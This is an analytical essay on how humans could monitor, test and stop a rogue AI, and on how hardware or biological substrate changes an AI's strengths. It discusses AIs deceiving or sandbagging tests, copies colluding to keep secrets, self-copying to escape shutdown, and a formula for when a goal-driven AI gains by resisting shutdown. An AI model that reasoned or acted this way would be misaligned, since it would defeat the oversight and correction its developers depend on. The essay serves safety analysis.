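Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could keep trying to kill everyone for as long as it liked. It could make some people kill others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons. This is a good objection to the idea that dispersal would protect us indefinitely, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control and wants us dead. RAND's findings are more useful for the period before an AI takes control, when an attack that left many survivors could still fail.

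### What humans can do to hardware and software

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's list has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, enough to power about 52 million brains. Nobody can hide a site like that, since it needs power lines, cooling equipment and a contract with an electricity company. Grid operators can also disconnect it.

Hiding one copy of an AI is much easier than hiding many. Suppose a model fits on one server that draws 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. The largest site could run roughly 100,000 copies, while a single copy could run in an ordinary office. Control over electricity therefore helps humans limit how big an AI gets, but won't necessarily help them find every copy.

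A few governments could cut off an AI's supply of new advanced chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Governments could also record who owns high-end chips and require the chips to transmit their location, much as inspectors keep track of nuclear material. These measures would not switch off chips that are already installed.

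Humans also have powers over the software that they lack over one another. Developers can question a model, erase its memory of the exchange, and repeat the interview thousands of times with slightly different wording, which police can't do with a suspect. If the model misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000, 3,000 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Developers can then save the copy that misbehaved, study it, and restore an earlier version.

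Testing is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. The AI Security Institute checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. If a system behaved well whenever it suspected a test, even 3,000 clean results would not show how it behaves outside tests. Developers can also examine every weight in the model and record every intermediate calculation. That is far more than a neuroscientist can see in a living brain, but researchers still understand only a small part of what those numbers do.

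### Failures that all the copies share

Identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a sentence that makes one copy ignore its instructions will probably work on every copy until the developer fixes the problem. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some now take experts much longer to find. Defenders could use such a weakness against a hostile AI, but criminals could also use one to take over a friendly AI.

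Shared flaws also make it harder to rely on many AIs to keep one another in check. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions depend on the same models, their failures may become correlated. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, about 50 will be misaligned and the other 950 can help stop them. If the systems are all copies of one model, there is a 95% chance that none is misaligned and a 5% chance that all are.

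Similarity between copies could also help a conspiracy. If each of 100 human conspirators independently has a 1% chance of going to the police, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A hundred copies of an AI with the same goals might all keep the secret. Sotala lists perfect cooperation among the advantages that digital minds could have. But copies with identical weights can still make different decisions if they have different instructions and experiences. Humans could exploit these differences by asking one copy to report on the others.

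### Stopping an AI that has already spread

An AI that can copy itself may be hard to stop by pulling the plug, which is how many people imagine humans would win. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach. The developer could still shut down the copies it knows about and controls. If copies are running elsewhere, people may have to choose between leaving them alone and shutting down systems that everyone depends on.

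*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Walls weaken the pulse, so the computers in a data centre might survive even if the electricity grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

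The second option is to shut down the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links, so Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful time. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would be easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Losing the internet would disrupt banking, public safety and essential infrastructure. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it, without using the internet.

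The third is to release specialised AI programs that would use up computing power the rogue AI could otherwise use, or find and delete it. Vermeer regards this as speculative, because nobody knows whether such programs would work against a sophisticated opponent, and they could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three responses is likely to be reliable, that preventing the situation is far more important than any of them, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately assumes a severe scenario, in which the AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world, poses a catastrophic threat and can survive without human maintainers. Where humans can identify particular targets, he thinks less destructive measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

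Vermeer's first two options rely on the fact that people don't run on electricity, so humans can in principle use weapons that harm computers but not human bodies. But hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries depend on electronics, and a pulse strong enough to stop the AI could kill a great many people. An AI that has its own robots would not suffer comparable damage from a disease that attacks people.

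The balance between the two sides therefore depends on when the conflict happens, as the table shows.

| Property | Whom it favours while AI needs humans | Once AI is self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying and backups | Humans while they control the hardware, an AI that has escaped | The AI, which can build hardware for more copies |
| Shared learning | Developers, who use it in training; escaped copies gain less if their connections are slow | The AI, if it has its own data centres and fast links |
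| Speed | The AI, except where physical work sets the pace | The AI, and by more if its robots work faster than people |
| Editing its own code | Mostly humans, who control training | The AI, if it can keep its goals intact |
| No direct harm from disease, famine or bad air | The AI, but it would lose the people who maintain it | The AI, strongly |
| Need for power and chips | Humans | Humans only if they can attack its power stations and factories |
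| Ability to stop, test and inspect it | Humans, unless it escapes or deceives the tests | The AI, if it controls its own hardware |
| Failures shared by all copies | Either side | Either side, though the AI could make its copies more varied |

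## The same AI on a biological or analogue substrate

If an AI were a brain in a laboratory, it would lose many of the advantages that digital hardware gives an AI in a conflict, but it's less clear whether it would stop being dangerous. We can find out what the hardware contributes by holding an AI's goals and abilities fixed and changing only what it runs on.

Suppose an AI's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, and it is better than the best human teams at engineering and persuasion. It gains as much from staying alive if it runs on nerve cells as from staying switched on if it runs on chips, because it can't prove anything afterwards. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it does better by resisting shutdown whenever c < q × W, where c is the number of theorems it gives up by resisting, q is the chance that people will stop it, and W is the number of theorems still ahead. q and W need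 not change with the substrate, but c does. A program can resist with little effort by copying itself to another server, which a brain in a tank can't do.

Carlsmith says his worry extends to new biological agents. A common argument for worrying about agents more intelligent than we are doesn't involve computers. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, mainly because we are more intelligent, so if chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have thought carefully first.

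Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, while people can steer much of the process that produces a new kind of mind. This second difference concerns how a mind is made, which is easy to confuse with what it is made of.

### A human brain on a computer

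The best case for telling the two apart is whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a particular brain as a program. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation, which only has to match what the brain does. An emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes behind that behavior. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might write just like her, but if you asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday or say that it couldn't.

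Nobody is close to doing this for a human. Researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, controlled by a model of a fly's brain. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that much of the underlying brain model is guesswork. The model takes its wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from a real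 fly, but it gives every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human emulation will likely take decades.

An emulation would be as digital as any chatbot. It would need chips and electricity but no food or air, and people could pause it, save it and restore an earlier version. However, it would be much bulkier than a chatbot. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates that the state of a human brain's synapses would fill 3 to 5 petabytes. Over the 10-gigabit connection that could send a trillion-weight model in 27 minutes, sending 3 petabytes would take

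3 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days

and sending 5 petabytes would take 46 days.

The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Most of the memo's range therefore seems to depend on some compression. At about 700 watts each, 20,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, compared with the 20 watts a brain uses to do the same work.

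Speed would also be disappointing. The program has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. The calculations alone take about 11 microseconds a step. Running at ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds, so the memo estimates a limit of about five times human speed. In 2024, a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, all simplified, took about five days on 14,000 chips to run one hour of brain activity.

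The memo's estimates are rough and were made with help from the AI model Claude. A compressed emulation might need far less hardware, though nobody knows how well it would preserve the person. Still, the estimates show that being digital doesn't by itself make a mind fast or easy to copy. A program that has to imitate every synapse must do a lot of computation that a purpose-built AI can skip.

The emulation's motives would come from the person scanned, so an accurate emulation of a woman who loved her children would love them too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that an uploaded human would be very powerful and cut off from humanity. But it also describes such a person as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", where AGI means an AI with general abilities like ours. If so, the extra safety comes from the person's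 motives, since the emulation runs on the same chips as other AI. An emulated dictator would run on those chips too, and his motives could make him dangerous.

Emulation may also alter human motives. Most brain models leave out how synapses change over hours and days, so they can't form new memories. Drugs, hormones and lost sleep affect those changes in real brains, and according to the memo, a flawed emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane. The memo also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Schons took up brain emulation partly because he hoped it would make AI share our values, but he says he is now less certain that it would.

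Being digital could also lead an agent to act differently on the same values. Suppose an emulated philanthropist wants to support as many happy lives as possible. If emulations needed little enough power, she might decide that a wheat field would do more good covered in solar panels. She would be wrong at 14 megawatts per emulation, but that figure could fall a long way. Her motives would still be human, but running on chips would give her a new reason to want our land.

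### Humans or animals engineered for intelligence

By contrast, a superintelligent engineered organism would need food. Someone might produce one by editing the genes of a human or another animal until its brain far outperformed ours.

This is also a long way off. Carlsmith notes that people already breed and genetically modify animals, but that none of them can plan, learn or communicate as we can. Some fertility companies rank embryos by predicted intelligence, though choosing the top-ranked one probably raises expected IQ by only a few points.

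An engineered organism that breathed our air would have its own reasons to keep the air breathable, avoid runaway warming, and be careful with any disease it could catch. These shared needs would not give it a reason to keep us alive, just as breathing the same air as foxes doesn't stop farmers from shooting them. Shared needs could also cause conflict, since an organism that needed wheat might want all the fields where we grow ours.

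By Gause's law, competition depends on sharing a scarce resource, and an organism that ate what we eat would share nearly all of them. Food production takes up about a third of the world's land, or roughly 6,200 square metres per person. Solar panels that yield 40 watts per square metre could power a 10-kilowatt AI server from 250 square metres. On these figures:

| One mind | Land needed |
|---|---|
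| An AI on one 10-kilowatt server | 250 m² |
| An engineered organism that eats as we do | 6,200 m² |
| A human emulation at 14 megawatts | 350,000 m² |

The organism therefore needs about 25 times as much land as the server, while the emulation needs as much land as 56 people do. These estimates leave out mines, factories and the land for buildings, and the figure of a third of the world's land includes a lot of poor pasture. But they are enough to show that sharing our biology can make a mind a closer competitor, and that a digital mind can need either much less land than a living one or more.

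The organism would multiply far more slowly than the server's software. If engineered people doubled their numbers every 20 years, growing from 1,000 to about a million would take ten doublings, or 200 years, and each generation would need schooling. Software could multiply by the same factor in hours on enough hardware.

Biology would also limit how far engineers could enlarge a brain. Carlsmith notes that nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second at most, about a million times slower than light. In a brain 100 metres across, a signal travelling at 200 metres a second would take half a second to cross. Light would cross a computer of that size in a third of a microsecond.

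An engineered organism would be easier to stop than a digital AI in some ways and harder in others. It would have no backups, so killing it once would be enough, and guards could lock it up. But it would have no off switch, and it could survive in the wild without a power supply. Its keepers also couldn't restore an earlier version if it turned against them. If it were human, killing it as a precaution would be murder, and most of us would rightly hesitate much longer than we would before shutting down a server.

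We can also infer little about an AI's intentions from its physical needs. A human and a tiger engineered to be far more intelligent than we are would need the same oxygen and similar temperatures, but the human comes from a species that lives in groups and the tiger from one that mostly lives alone. Few people would be equally happy with either in charge. If LeCun and Zador are right that evolution gave us our taste for dominance, engineered humans might even be more dangerous than ordinary AI, because they would inherit it. But they might also inherit our affection for other people, which developers have to try to train into ordinary AI.

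When a reader asked Ellen whether substrate-needs convergence would still apply if companies bioengineered creatures to do the work of advanced AI, he said it wouldn't, or would only to a limited extent. He was still worried about what such creatures would do in the long run if people used them as slaves, and added that the original problem would return if the creatures uploaded their minds to networked machines.

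The concession follows from his premises, since the thesis depends on hardware needing conditions that harm living cells. If anything, it goes slightly too far. The microbes that poisoned their neighbours with oxygen were also living cells, and an engineered organism that thrived at 45°C could still favour a planet that killed us. The protection in this case comes from the organism needing the same conditions as humans, which not all living things do.

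### Computers built from living neurons

The third case already exists in a very modest form. In August 2026, a university, a data-centre operator and the Australian company Cortical Labs switched on a rack of 20 living-neuron computers in Singapore (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). Each unit, called a CL1, has human neurons growing on a silicon chip. Electrodes send the cells signals that represent, for example, events in a video game, and software reads their responses as moves. Cortical Labs has shown a CL1 playing the shooter Doom and plans up to 1,000 units in Singapore, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*.

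A CL1 contains human cells, but that doesn't give it human motives. The neurons have no childhood, hormones or family, and they play Doom because of how engineers wired and stimulated them. An emulated person, by contrast, has human motives without any human cells. A safety argument based on an AI's similarity to humans should therefore rest on its motives rather than on whether it contains human brain cells.

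These living-neuron computers are far too small to be a threat. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800,000 neurons per unit and 16 million for the rack, about as many as a frog has, though other reports give 200,000 per unit. The IO+ article also notes that nobody has published benchmarks comparing the rack with ordinary servers.

Living neurons also lose much of the brain's thrift when they grow on chips. The rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts, including life support. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so matching it would take

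86 billion / 16 million ≈ 5,400 racks

which would use 4 to 5 megawatts. If each unit has only 200,000 neurons, the figure is four times higher, around 17 to 22 megawatts. Denser cultures might do much better, and the number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. But for now, living neurons wouldn't let anyone run a large mind on the power of a light bulb.

If the theorem-proving AI did run on such a machine, it would depend on people more than any chip does. Technicians feed the cells every three days and give them a mixture of gases, according to RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»*, a Russian news report. The cells last up to six months. Nobody can copy everything they have learned into fresh cells, so the AI would have to teach its replacement or lose its work. If it couldn't pass on its goal, it would have at most six months of theorems to protect, so W would be small and it would have less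 reason to resist shutdown. If it could pass it on, it might be very eager to move to chips.

An AI running on living neurons would have less of a stake in the living world than its cells suggest. Neurons need sugar, oxygen and warmth, but a machine can supply all three inside a sealed box. Someone could kill the AI within days by stopping deliveries of sugar or oxygen, but if it had its own sugar factory and oxygen tanks, it would have little reason to care about conditions outside. Its pumps, electrodes and chips would still need mines and factories, so substrate-needs convergence, if true, would apply to most of the machine.

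### Analogue and brain-like chips

Brain-like hardware can be digital, though people often use "brain-like" and "analogue" as if they meant the same thing. Intel's Loihi research chips use digital circuits to pass signals in brief spikes, as neurons do. An AI on such a chip might use less power, but people could copy it as exactly as any other program.

A truly analogue chip stores a weight as a physical quantity, such as how easily a tiny component conducts electricity. If you apply a voltage, the current that flows is the voltage times the conductance. Currents from several components add up where their wires join. Two inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, passing through components with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, produce

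0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 microamperes

Some analogue chips can multiply and add without fetching numbers from memory, which saves energy. These operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Analogue chips remain mostly experimental or confined to small devices, and no leading AI model is known to depend on them.

This is Hinton's mortal computation, since no two chips have quite the same components. Suppose that copying each weight to another chip adds a random error of 1%, and that someone then copies the copy, and so on. If the errors are independent, after n rounds they grow to about

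1% × √n

or 10% after 100 rounds, much like a photocopy of a photocopy. But engineers can avoid the build-up by measuring the original once and keeping the results in a digital file. Every new chip then has an error of only 1%, and if the AI can tolerate that, it is nearly as easy to copy as a digital one. Mortality is therefore a matter of how precisely people can measure and set the components.

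An analogue AI would need the same mines, chip factories and power stations as a digital one, and it wouldn't need fresh air either, so comparing their needs doesn't support the substrate argument. Analogue hardware could make shutdown easier or harder. If no digital file existed, destroying one machine might destroy the AI permanently. But if the AI needed only 20 watts, as a brain does, it could run on a battery in a rucksack, and grid operators would have no way to detect it.

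### Can we really hold capability fixed?

A critic could object that the comparison is unfair because some of a digital AI's capabilities come from being digital. If we imagine a laboratory brain as powerful as an AI with a million copies, we have assumed away the main effect of the hardware.

The objection is right about how strong each AI would be in practice. A lorry does more damage than a car mainly because it weighs more, so comparing the two at equal weight would hide most of the difference in danger. Likewise, comparing AIs at equal capability can show whether the substrate changes what an AI wants and what it would do after winning, but not how likely it is to win. To estimate that, we have to let the substrate change the AI's abilities.

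Even if we let abilities vary, an organism keeps some advantages because it can use computers. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could form groups and use technology as we do. An engineered genius could write software, hire programmers and run ordinary AI systems, which would give her much of the benefit of digital speed and copying. She still couldn't back herself up or pool memories with a thousand copies of herself, and she would be vulnerable to plagues. It's also possible that no biological mind will ever become powerful enough to overcome humanity, in which case the danger would depend on the digital substrate.

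The table compares the four cases, supposing that someone managed to build each at a high level of ability.

| | Human emulation | Engineered organism | Living-neuron computer | Analogue chips | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The person's, if the copy is accurate | Its species' drives, shaped by upbringing | Whatever training produces | Whatever training produces | How the mind was made |
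| Needs | Chips and a lot of electricity | Food, water and air | Sugar, oxygen and warmth, plus chips and electricity | Chips and perhaps little electricity | Substrate |
| Speed | Up to about five times human | Limited by nerve signals | Limited by nerve signals | Possibly as fast as digital chips | Both |
| Copying | Exact, but slow today | New bodies take years, and memories don't transfer | Not possible today | Approximate | Substrate |
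| Dependence on a living environment | None | Strong | Only through its supplies | None | Substrate |
| Shutdown | Easy to find and unplug, unless copies escape | No off switch, but no backups | Stop feeding the cells | Easy to destroy, perhaps hard to find | Mostly substrate |

An AI's speed depends on both its hardware and its design. An emulation can be much slower than an ordinary AI on identical chips because its makers copied a brain instead of designing something more efficient. Goals come from evolution, upbringing, training or the person whose brain was scanned. The substrate affects them only indirectly, by changing what an AI needs and which plans are easy to carry out. An engineered tiger that uploaded itself would no longer need meat or air, but it would otherwise keep a tiger's goals.
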